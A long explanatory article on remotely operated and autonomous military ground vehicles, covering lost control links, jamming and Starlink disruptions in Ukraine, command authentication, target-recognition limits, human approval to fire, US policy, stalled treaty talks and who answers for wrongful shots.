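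Silence on the control link can mean either that the operator has no orders to give or that contact has been lost. Engineers therefore make the control station send a short message many times a second, even when there is no command. The vehicle treats the link as lost when several messages in a row fail to arrive. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), about walking robots that explored tunnels and caves, describes a check that counts consecutive failed messages.

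The designer has to choose how many messages in a row the vehicle must miss before it treats the link as lost. Suppose the station sends ten messages a second and 10% go missing at random. A vehicle that reacts to five misses in a row detects a real loss in half a second, but raises a false alarm about once every three hours. Waiting for ten misses makes false alarms extremely rare but takes a full second, during which a vehicle at 30 miles an hour travels 13 metres. In practice, messages go missing in bursts, for instance when the vehicle passes behind a building, so false alarms would be more common than these figures imply.

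A link can also fail in only one direction. A jammer drowns out the signal at a receiver, so one close to the vehicle may block the operator's commands without affecting the vehicle's video. The operator can then watch the vehicle approach a ditch but cannot stop it. If commands are numbered and the vehicle sends back the number of the last one it received, the operator can tell that newer commands are not arriving.

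### Stop, retrace, finish or wait

Stopping is the simplest response to a failed link. The vehicle doesn't run into anything further ahead, and the operator knows roughly where to find it. But other drivers cannot see that the link has failed. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated about 186,000 situations based on recorded city traffic and found high collision rates when a remotely driven car braked hard to a standstill. The simulation shows that the danger is plausible but doesn't measure how often it would happen on real roads. A military convoy has the same problem. If two trucks are travelling at 30 miles an hour and brake equally hard, but the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, they will collide unless they are at least 20 metres apart. Gentler braking helps the driver behind but gives the first truck more time to drift off the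 road.

Near the front, a halted robot is also an easy target, and someone has to recover it. Asia Times describes a Ukrainian unit that adapted one of its TerMIT robots to recover other machines and planned to send a robot to retrieve one that had shut down near the front. Stopping is the wrong choice on an exposed road, especially if the robot blocks the only route for the vehicles behind it.

A vehicle that loses its link can retrace its route to where the link last worked, over ground it has already crossed. The CERBERUS robots did this until they regained contact. The patent *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots* describes a simpler method, in which the robot stores its recent commands and carries out their opposites, so the operator doesn't have to walk into danger to restore the signal. However, small errors grow when a robot replays commands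 without measuring its position. A two-degree heading error puts it 3.5 metres off course after 100 metres.

A robot that retraces its route to regain contact risks hitting mines laid in its old tracks, and the enemy can use a drone to follow it back to its operators. Retracing also doesn't help if a whole satellite service has failed, because the link will be no better 200 metres back. *When Good Comms Go Bad* considers other ways for a robot to regain contact, including moving to higher ground, open space or the last known position of the nearest teammate. On a battlefield, the first two would make the robot easier for the enemy to see.

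A vehicle that can drive itself may be able to finish its journey without the link. In *Real-Time Remote Control via VR over Limited Wireless Connectivity* (2024), a small robot that lost its operator took the shortest path to the last destination it had received. *RCAMP* (2017) describes software that also tries to restore the connection on the way to the goal. Jamming the link does not stop a supply robot that behaves this way from making its delivery. However, continuing is the wrong choice if the situation at the destination has changed, for example if the enemy has captured the trench since the robot set out and would receive the ammunition.

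To finish the journey without a link, the vehicle also needs software that can cope with the ground ahead, but a remote driver is most likely to have taken over where the software can't. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, give the example of a self-driving car that calls for a remote driver at a construction site. If the link fails while the remote driver is in control, neither the driver nor the software can control the car properly. They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can bring itself to a suitably safe stop, using a system built for that purpose. An army that applied this rule strictly would have to avoid much of the ground it needs to cross, but an operator could still check before each takeover what the vehicle would do if the link failed there.

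Unlike a vehicle that stops immediately, one that holds position first moves into cover, or stays at a post it already occupies, and keeps listening for the signal. This works well if the interruption is short. It also saves power, though a robot that waits too long may run out of battery or be captured. Waiting is the wrong choice for a robot carrying a soldier who is bleeding heavily.

With any of these responses, the vehicle can lock its weapons until a person regains contact. Losing the link then cannot lead to a shot that nobody approved, but the enemy can stop the weapons from firing by jamming the link. If a robot's machine gun is covering soldiers as they cross open ground, locking it may get them killed. Adding a cable as a second link would be a better remedy than letting the software choose targets. The lock does not have to include the active protection system, since no person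 controls its individual interceptions.

An army can also combine the responses. A supply robot might drive on for five seconds, pull into cover, wait ten minutes and then retrace its route, while one carrying a casualty would keep going towards the medics.

### Lost control in Syria and Ukraine

Russia's Uran-9, a tracked combat robot with a 30 mm cannon, had serious communication problems when Russia tested it in Syria. A.P. Anisimov, a researcher from a Russian Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in April 2018. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, operators could control it from an average of only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings. Task & Purpose gives its intended range as about 2,800 metres. At 300 to 500 metres, the operators would be within range of ordinary machine guns.

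The testers recorded 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. These figures do not give a failure rate without the total hours of operation. It is also unclear what "loss of control" meant, or whether jamming caused any of the losses. The durations still matter for design, because a robot that stopped and waited would have been back under control within a minute in 17 of the 19 cases, while one that kept driving at 10 kilometres an hour could have covered about 170 metres in that time. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, Anisimov listed short communication range among the problems of such robots worldwide.

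American troops have had similar trouble. Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, drove a Talon robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He writes for the Modern War Institute that his team's missions failed most often because they lost line of sight to the robot around buildings and ditches. When that happened, the team leader had to approach the bomb and disarm it by hand.

In Ukraine, Russian jamming adds to this, as does interference from Ukraine's own electronic equipment. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, believes that a robot without its control channel either stops or enters an uncontrolled state, according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says most ground robots depend on a constant link. None of these accounts gives the number of robots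 that jamming has stopped. Rivero attributes most losses to Russian drones, although a robot that has just lost its link is easier for a drone to hit.

A robot gets easier to jam as it approaches the enemy. If it is four kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from a jammer of equal power, in open space the jammer's signal reaches it 16 times as strongly as the operator's. One defence is for the robot's and operator's radios to hop between frequencies in a secret order. If they use 100 channels, a jammer that covers them all can put only a hundredth of its power into each, so its signal in each channel is about a sixth as strong as the operator's.

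Many ground robots have used simpler analogue radios, which Small Wars Journal describes as highly susceptible to jamming. Units have been adding relays and satellite links, but their cost slows adoption. Militarnyi's *HIMERA Developed Digital Radio Communication for Termit 2.0 UGV* reports that the Termit's maker plans to deliver a version with Ukrainian digital radios in 2026. HIMERA, which makes the radios, also produces relays that encrypt signals and hop between frequencies.

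### When the satellite service stops

A satellite link can fail across a whole front at once. Forces News reported that a software failure caused a worldwide Starlink outage lasting about two and a half hours. Ukrainian units continued their missions but carried out drone strikes without video.

The 2026 interruption that most clearly affected ground robots was the Russians' loss of Starlink. On 2 February, Ukraine introduced a "white list" of registered Starlink terminals, according to Gwara Media, and SpaceX disconnected terminals in the area that were not on it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports that a Ukrainian commander said on 10 March that many Russian ground robots now had soldiers beside them, apparently to steer them with handheld consoles. This is a Ukrainian account of an enemy's difficulties, but it is plausible, and RBC-Ukraine reports a similar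 assessment from Ukrainian military intelligence. The robots could still move, but steering them this way exposed the people whom remote control was meant to protect.

In October, Ukraine also began losing connections on fast-moving vehicles that used Starshield, SpaceX's military service. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) gives the speed limit as 160 kilometres an hour on 14 October and 60 to 80 the next day, before it rose again. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports failures at 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, but puts the increase to 160 on 15 October. A summary in The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) mentions dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds and cancelled missions.

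Speed limits like these mainly affect aircraft. A ground robot driving at 10 or 20 kilometres an hour stays far below even the lowest of them, and there is little sign that the October restrictions stopped any ground robots. The same is true of the new limit of 161 kilometres an hour that President Zelensky complained of in November. SpaceX told Altman (2026) "This is false" in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*. Two days later, Militarnyi's *SpaceX Cited Technical Reasons for Starshield Restrictions on Ukraine* (2026) reported that the company blamed technical problems.

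Whoever was responsible, an operator in Kyiv with a second link that doesn't use the same satellites would depend less on a foreign company, and perhaps a foreign government, to stop a robot at the front.

### Proving who sent a command

A vehicle must have a receiver for outside messages to accept an override, and an enemy who can imitate the operator can send commands through the same receiver. Nitu warns that in the worst case an enemy could make remotely operated vehicles fire on one another or drive off to be captured.

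Authentication is the usual protection against faked commands. The control station and the vehicle share a secret number, called a key. For each command, the station uses the key to calculate a short code and sends both the command and the code. The vehicle repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. With a code of 64 binary digits, a random guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Each command also needs a new number, or the enemy could record a genuine command and transmit it again later.

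None of this prevents jamming, or helps if the enemy captures a working control station or infects one with malicious software. An army can limit the damage from a capture by giving each vehicle a different key and cancelling the keys of any equipment it loses.

Strict checks can also lock out an army's own people. ArmyInform's *Russians Face a Frontline Catastrophe After Starlink Shutdown* (2026) reports that the white list for Starlink terminals caused problems for Ukrainians who had not promptly registered their private ones. A vehicle could similarly reject its operator if its key had expired or its clock was wrong.

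### A false "stop" and a false "fire"

A false order to fire can kill civilians or the army's own soldiers, whereas a false order to stop usually causes a delay and perhaps the loss of the vehicle. If the vehicle already stops when it loses its link, an enemy can halt it with a jammer instead of a fake order, so strict checks on the stop command add little protection.

Suppose a fleet receives 10,000 genuine stop commands and 10 false ones, and a strict check rejects all the false commands but also 1% of the genuine ones. The check prevents 10 needless halts, but the vehicles ignore 100 real orders to stop, some of which may have been meant to avoid hitting someone. Now suppose there are 1,000 genuine orders to fire and five false ones. If a wrongful shot is ten times as bad as a missed target, obeying every order does as much harm as 50 missed targets, while the same strict check leads to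 only 10. An army should therefore require little proof for a stop command and strong proof for an order to fire. An order to unlock a weapon or resume driving also needs strong proof, because it removes a protection.

These numbers would change if the enemy could send false commands at will. A faked stop command is most useful against vehicles that keep driving when they lose contact, since jamming alone would not halt them. It could be deadly if it stopped a whole column under artillery fire.

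A vehicle that obeys every command works normally until the enemy learns to imitate its operator, and then it can quickly do great harm. If several vehicles share a key, they can all fail at once. A vehicle that rejects doubtful commands is more likely to fail by ignoring its real operator, particularly when a poor signal damages the messages. An enemy might exploit this by sending obvious fakes until the vehicle stops accepting any commands.

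Nitu considers it very hard for a machine to judge whether a command is genuine, and suggests that the only true remedy is to let the vehicle operate fully autonomously when it has no link or can't verify the one it has. This is often reasonable for driving, but with weapons it would let the enemy choose when human control ends by switching on a jammer.

### The drone that landed in Iran

In December 2011, Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170, a secret reconnaissance drone. Iran said its forces had brought it down electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Nitu writes that some interference with the drone's link "almost certainly" took place, but this is an inference from the drone's condition and Iran's publicity. The drone might also have survived if it had glided down after a fault, so the public evidence does not settle what happened.

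Nitu also raises the possibility that Iran sent false GPS signals without interfering with the command link. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals, so imitation signals with the wrong timing can make it report the wrong place. A drone whose receiver wrongly places it over its home airfield may land somewhere else. Authenticating the operator's commands would not prevent this, because the drone would be following a genuine instruction using a false position.

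A ground vehicle can check its GPS position against its wheel rotation and the landmarks its lidar detects. If GPS suddenly places it 500 metres from the position calculated from its wheels, it can stop relying on GPS. A gradual error is harder to catch, and it is serious if the vehicle may use its weapons only inside a marked area, because the vehicle could fire outside that area.

### Permission granted in advance

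A commander can reduce the effect of a broken link by deciding beforehand what the vehicle may do alone. The CERBERUS robots normally turned back when they lost contact, but their supervisor could let them explore out of range for a set time. An army can also limit a vehicle's authority by area, task and type of target.

| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay within 200 metres of the marked road | False GPS signals shift the boundary |
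| Time | Permission ends at 05:00 | Friendly troops arrive early |
| Task | Deliver the load, then return | The soldiers waiting for it have moved |
| Target type | Tracked armoured vehicles only | The software mistakes a tractor for a tank |

The limits are most useful in combination. A vehicle might be allowed to fire only at tracked armoured vehicles, on one stretch of road, between 04:00 and 05:00. If any condition fails, it must hold fire. The US directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires a weapon to end an engagement or request further instructions if it can't complete the engagement within the time and area its operators intended.

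The older such limits are, the less likely the commander would still choose them, even though they may still work exactly as written. Suppose that events important enough to change the commander's decision happen at random, once every eight hours on average. The chance that no such event has happened is 88% after one hour and 61% after four.

People have long used weapons that they cannot call back. An artillery crew loses control of a shell when it fires, but the shell usually lands within a couple of minutes. A landmine can kill someone decades after a soldier lays it, and it would be odd to say that the soldier controls that explosion. A vehicle with permission to fire for several hours falls between these cases. The commander has decided where and when it may attack, but nobody controls the individual shots, and the vehicle may meet a surrendering crew or a family in a borrowed army truck.

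Whether a commander's earlier decision still counts as meaningful control depends on how much can change before the vehicle acts. For driving, limits set in the evening can be good enough all night if the route is closed to civilians and the vehicle can stop for people. Limits that old are much weaker grounds for firing, especially near a village, where even an hour may be too long. A commander can make permission to fire expire every few minutes unless an operator renews it. The enemy could then disable the gun by jamming the renewal signal, but this is usually a smaller drawback than leaving the gun free to fire on outdated orders.

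## Who decides to fire, and who answers for it

Many people who would let a machine drive still want a person to authorise each shot. A shot can't be undone, whereas an operator can often correct a driving mistake by reversing. Whether a shot is right also depends on who the target is and what the attack is meant to achieve, and the vehicle's sensors can't detect most of that. If the vehicle kills the wrong people, the victims' families and the army's own lawyers will want to know who decided to fire, and a court can't try software for the deaths.

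### The test at Fort Knox

DARPA's demonstration on 15 October 2026 clearly separated driving from firing. Campbell and Slayton report that US European Command, which is responsible for American forces in Europe, wanted to know whether self-driving vehicles could go ahead of its troops and find the enemy. Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies.

The operator sent out the four vehicles after satellite images showed a simulated threat. According to 商傳媒, this was the first attempt to link satellite imagery to the movements of a small ground unit. When the lead vehicle detected a possible target, it stopped on the hillside and waited for instructions. It carried a small drone that could inspect the target more closely or carry an explosive to it. Two other vehicles moved up to cover the lead vehicle, and a person then fired the simulated rocket.

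When deciding whether to fire, the operator had the satellite pictures and whatever the vehicles had sent back about what they detected. It is unclear whether that was live video, a still image or only a labelled mark on a map. An operator who sees only a mark labelled "armoured vehicle" can check little more than whether the location is plausible, while one with a sharp picture might notice a red cross on the roof or children beside the wheels. The drone could have supplied a view from another angle.

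The test is good evidence that software can do the moving and searching while a person keeps control of the weapon, but weak evidence about how well people make the decision to fire, because the target was simulated and stood on a firing range. DARPA planned more tests for December to find out what soldiers thought of the system. Requiring approval also caused a delay that a real enemy could exploit, since the lead vehicle had to sit on a hillside until somebody answered.

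### What target recognition produces

Automatic target recognition is software that searches camera images for objects of military interest. It typically draws a box around each object, gives it a label such as "tank" or "person", and adds a confidence score. It then follows the object from one image to the next. The vehicle can also aim its gun if it has a laser to measure the distance.

None of these outputs establishes that the object is an enemy. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so correctly labeling a tank as a T-72 does not show whose it is. Someone labeled "person" may be a soldier, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender.

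Recognising a target is a different task from driving. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, told AFCEA that detecting enemy forces was a "next-level skill" that would typically need different sensors and algorithms. At the time, the driving software had no category for barbed wire fences.

Distance limits what any program can recognise. At two kilometres, a thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a three-degree field of view captures a scene 105 metres across, or about 16 centimetres per pixel. A vehicle 2.3 metres high spans 14 pixels, while a person half a metre wide spans three. John Johnson, a US Army researcher, found in 1958 that human viewers needed the equivalent of about two pixels across an object to detect it half the time, eight to tell a tank from a truck, and 13 to identify the model. Software doesn't follow exactly the same rule, but it is limited by the same pixels. This camera's image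 would probably be enough to identify the vehicle and detect the person, but not to tell whether the person was holding a rifle or a tool.

False alarms can take up much of an operator's time. If a program checks ten pictures a second and raises one false alarm in every 10,000, it raises one about every 17 minutes. Four vehicles together raise one about every four minutes. A designer can remove many of these by requiring the object to appear in several pictures in a row, but that doesn't help when a rock looks like a tank in all of them.

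Recognition programs have also failed badly when the pictures differed from their training data. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that seemed to be about 90% accurate at finding missiles. When the pictures came from a different angle, its accuracy was closer to 25%, but its confidence did not fall to match. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how eight US marines reached a DARPA robot without its software detecting them. Engineers had trained the software on marines walking. Two of the eight somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. Programs have improved greatly since then, but an enemy will still look for whatever the training pictures left out.

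### ATLAS and the last three seconds

ATLAS, a test programme, is the US Army's best-known attempt to put targeting software in a combat vehicle. It was meant to make crews at least three times as fast. The gunner would still decide whether to fire, and Nitu quotes a description of the system as "a second set of eyes that's just really fast".

After news stories in 2019 about AI-powered killing machines, the Army updated its notice with a reminder that the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons applied. It later changed "Automated" in the programme's full name to "Aided". The Army doesn't appear to have published a trial that confirms the threefold gain, or to have put the system into general service under that name. Similar work continues. A photograph in Air University's *Tech Test*, taken at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in June 2026, shows a vehicle with "weapon autonomy" software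 on its remotely operated gun mount.

Suppose a gunner takes 12 seconds to find a target, aim and fire, including three seconds to decide whether to shoot. To deliver the promised threefold gain in speed without shortening that decision, the software has to do nine seconds of searching and aiming in one. The decision then takes up three-quarters of the total time instead of a quarter. Even if the software worked instantly, the three-second decision would limit the process to four times its original speed. An army that wants more speed will therefore be tempted to shorten the decision or remove it.

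### American rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is its 2023 Directive 3000.09, which requires a weapon's design to leave its commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't use "in the loop" as its standard. In a 2018 paper for a UN meeting, American diplomats explained that the appropriate level could differ between weapons and that human judgment did not have to mean manual control. A commander who decides where, when and against what kind of target a vehicle may fire could meet this standard without seeing any individual target.

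American policy doesn't forbid a vehicle like those at Fort Knox from firing without human approval. If DARPA removed the approval step, the vehicle would become an autonomous weapon. Senior officials would normally have to review it before formal development and again before the army fielded it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A policy update pending in July 2026 could change these rules.

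The Army is already automating more of the process against drones than against people. In an April 2026 test at Fort Hood, a sensor on one vehicle detected and classified a hostile drone and sent an engagement command to an autonomous weapon on another, according to the U.S. Army's *1st Cavalry Division tests 'Golden Shield' counter-drone system*. The drone had nobody aboard, so a mistake was less likely to kill someone. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that human decision-making remains central to the Army's approach, and that a new Army command will prioritize "autonomous fires", among other systems, for fielding by fiscal year 2028. That phrase could cover weapons that still need a person's approval to fire.

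The Pentagon also has softer guidance, which its staff have followed unevenly. Its 2021 memo sets out six principles for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow the memo, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with it. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The office that helps to teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

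Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable rate, and several were at an early stage. The survey was also about the memo, not Directive 3000.09, so it doesn't show that anyone broke the weapons rules. Still, an army would learn through monitoring that a recognition program had started to fail in a new place. The auditors asked the Pentagon to clarify the responsible office's duties and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

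### No treaty in November

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to consider what *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) describes as a possible basis for a future instrument. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a legally binding text, counted 98 states in favour of one by the middle of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

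The convention works by consensus, so 98 supporters cannot outvote one opponent. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, at the end, rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that an expert group will keep drafting the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding.

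Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the current talks, as other governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Russia and the United States never joined that ban, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it. If the main countries developing autonomous weapons did not join the new treaty, it would put moral pressure on them but would not bind them.

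In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and all those that target people. It recommended that other autonomous weapons be limited in the type of target, area, duration and situation, and be supervised by humans with time to intervene. Under these proposals, a vehicle that waits for approval before each shot would remain legal. One that attacked tanks by itself might be legal in open country with no civilians nearby, but one that attacked foot soldiers by itself would be banned.

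The laws of war already apply to every weapon. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. That seems to require someone or something able to notice this and stop the attack. But lawyers disagree about how long an "attack" lasts. If it is a single shot, someone has to check each shot, but if it is a six-hour mission against an armoured column, checks at the start and from time to time might be enough.

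### Judging people and weighing harm

Distinction, one of the two main rules behind the legal case for human approval, requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. A soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who picks up a weapon and joins the fighting becomes one for as long as they take part. These changes depend on what people are doing and why, so a program that labels objects by their shape will miss many of them. People miss them too, especially on a blurred thermal image, but they can at least use what they learned about the area in a briefing.

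Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying a truck parked beside an occupied house may be lawful if the truck is about to launch missiles at a city, and unlawful if it is carrying blankets. The truck can look the same from the vehicle's position in both cases. There is also no agreed unit for comparing civilian lives with a military gain, so an engineer cannot simply write the rule as a formula.

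A commander can avoid part of this difficulty by setting a stricter rule than the law, such as forbidding the vehicle to fire when it detects any building within 200 metres. Proportionality requires that a person has weighed the harm against the advantage, and that the situation when the vehicle fires is still much as that person expected. It doesn't follow that a person must approve every shot.

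The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, someone should at least consider the victim as a human being before killing them. A common objection is that artillery already kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and that a gunner who approves a warm shape on a screen after two seconds hardly considers the person either. This seems a poor reason to dismiss the argument, which also counts against the two-second approval and gives an army a reason to make approval a real decision.

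### Speed, fear and an opponent who goes first

Speed is the main military argument against approval. Suppose two vehicles see each other at the same moment, each shot has a 70% chance of destroying its target, and each gun takes five seconds to reload. One vehicle fires after one second, while the other needs three more seconds for a person's approval. They then take turns, and the one that fires first wins with a probability of

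0.7 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.77

A three-second delay therefore turns an even fight into one the slower side loses about three times in four. But if the slower side had spotted its opponent four seconds earlier, it would have fired first and had the 77% chance of winning itself. Better sensors, a drone overhead or a hidden position can easily help more than removing the approval. Many uses of ground robots, such as holding a road junction for weeks, rarely involve such duels.

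Restraint is harder to agree on because an opponent might be the first to drop human approval. If one army's vehicles fire without waiting for approval, the other army's will lose some duels, and its generals will want to drop approval too. This would be hard to prevent by treaty, because the approval step may be a single software setting. Inspectors can count tanks, but an army could change that setting in minutes after they left.

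An army facing such an opponent doesn't have to copy it everywhere. Vehicles that fire at anything their software recognises as a target will fire at decoys, wasting ammunition and revealing their own positions. The earlier veto calculation suggests that a commander could require human approval to fire near a village but not against an armoured column in open country.

Others argue that machines would commit fewer crimes than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has pointed out that a robot feels no fear or anger and has less need to shoot first to save itself. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians who were not fighting, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that such civilians deserved dignity and respect.

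This is a strong argument for taking people out of the vehicle, but a much weaker one for taking them out of the decision to fire. An operator in a distant city is not in danger from the target either, so they can also wait before firing. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired partly because they believed a missile was coming at them. An army could also combine human approval with Arkin's idea by letting software block a person's shot at anything it identifies as an ambulance, although soldiers might be killed if the software misidentified an attacking vehicle as one.

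### When the operator takes the blame

When a named person must approve every shot, it is easy to blame that person for faults elsewhere. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, an operator with little real control can absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers.

A civilian case shows how hard it can be to divide blame fairly. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez and Uber's safety practices. Vasquez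 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against the company.

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, had enough time to look up, so some of the blame was fair. An operator of armed vehicles may not have enough time to check a target. Suppose one operator oversees four vehicles, and each reports a possible target every 20 seconds. The operator gets 12 reports a minute and has five seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, the operator can check only four reports a minute and has to guess or refuse on the other eight. If a guess kills a civilian, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever assigned four vehicles to one person.

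An army can also weaken human override as a safeguard by judging each override by its result. In the earlier targeting example, vetoes halved the total harm even though more than three-quarters of them stopped a correct shot. An army that punished operators for every enemy who escaped would punish them for following a good policy. They would soon learn to approve whatever the machine proposed, because it is easier to defend following the software's recommendation than wrongly overruling it.

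It is fairer to ask who could have prevented the mistake.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The operator had a clear picture and enough time, but approved without looking | The operator |
| The operator had three seconds and a blurred picture | The commander who set the workload, or the designer of the display |
| The vehicle fought in terrain where nobody had tested its software | The commander, if the tested limits were known |
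| A software update introduced the error | The people who wrote and approved the update |
| Headquarters knew of civilians nearby but told nobody | The staff at headquarters |

More than one row can apply to the same shot, and a careless operator remains responsible even if the display was also poor.

### Whether the commander can answer for it

The usual reply to worries about a gap in responsibility is that the commander who sent the vehicle is responsible for what it does. Nitu traces this to an old legal principle that someone who acts through another is treated as having acted themselves. An advantage of this approach is that the commander is identified before anything goes wrong, and so has a reason to ask hard questions about the vehicle. Armies already treat artillery in much the same way, holding the officer who orders a bombardment responsible for what the shells do.

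Nitu finds the distance between authorising a mission and answering for a robot's killings "unsettling", and adds that a robot can't suffer and so can't be punished. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a stronger objection in 2007. He argued that if a machine's choices are truly its own, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for them, and pointless to blame the machine. The errors of present vehicles come from training data, settings and conditions of use that people chose, so these vehicles don't raise the problem in that form. But a commander may know little about those choices, particularly if engineers retrain the software in a day and send it straight to the front.

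Criminal law only partly covers harm done by autonomous vehicles. The doctrine of command responsibility punishes commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a machine doesn't commit crimes, so a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. That is possible if the commander sent a vehicle into a crowded town knowing it could not tell civilians from soldiers, but very difficult if the commander reasonably trusted a test report. The state can owe compensation for what its forces did even if nobody goes to prison.

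Even when a person decides to fire, a mistake may not lead to a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship with a full human crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that they had not known the building was a hospital. An army that wants someone to answer for a robot's mistakes therefore has to set down beforehand who may deploy the vehicle, who may change its software and how many vehicles one operator may supervise.

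Deciding who answers for a shot requires a record of each engagement. The vehicle can store the picture it sent to the operator, the label and score it gave the target, the time the operator had left to respond, and the operator's answer. Without these, investigators can establish who pressed the button but not whether that person could have recognised a mistake. The operator's display needs recording too, because a picture that was sharp on the vehicle may have been blurred on the screen.
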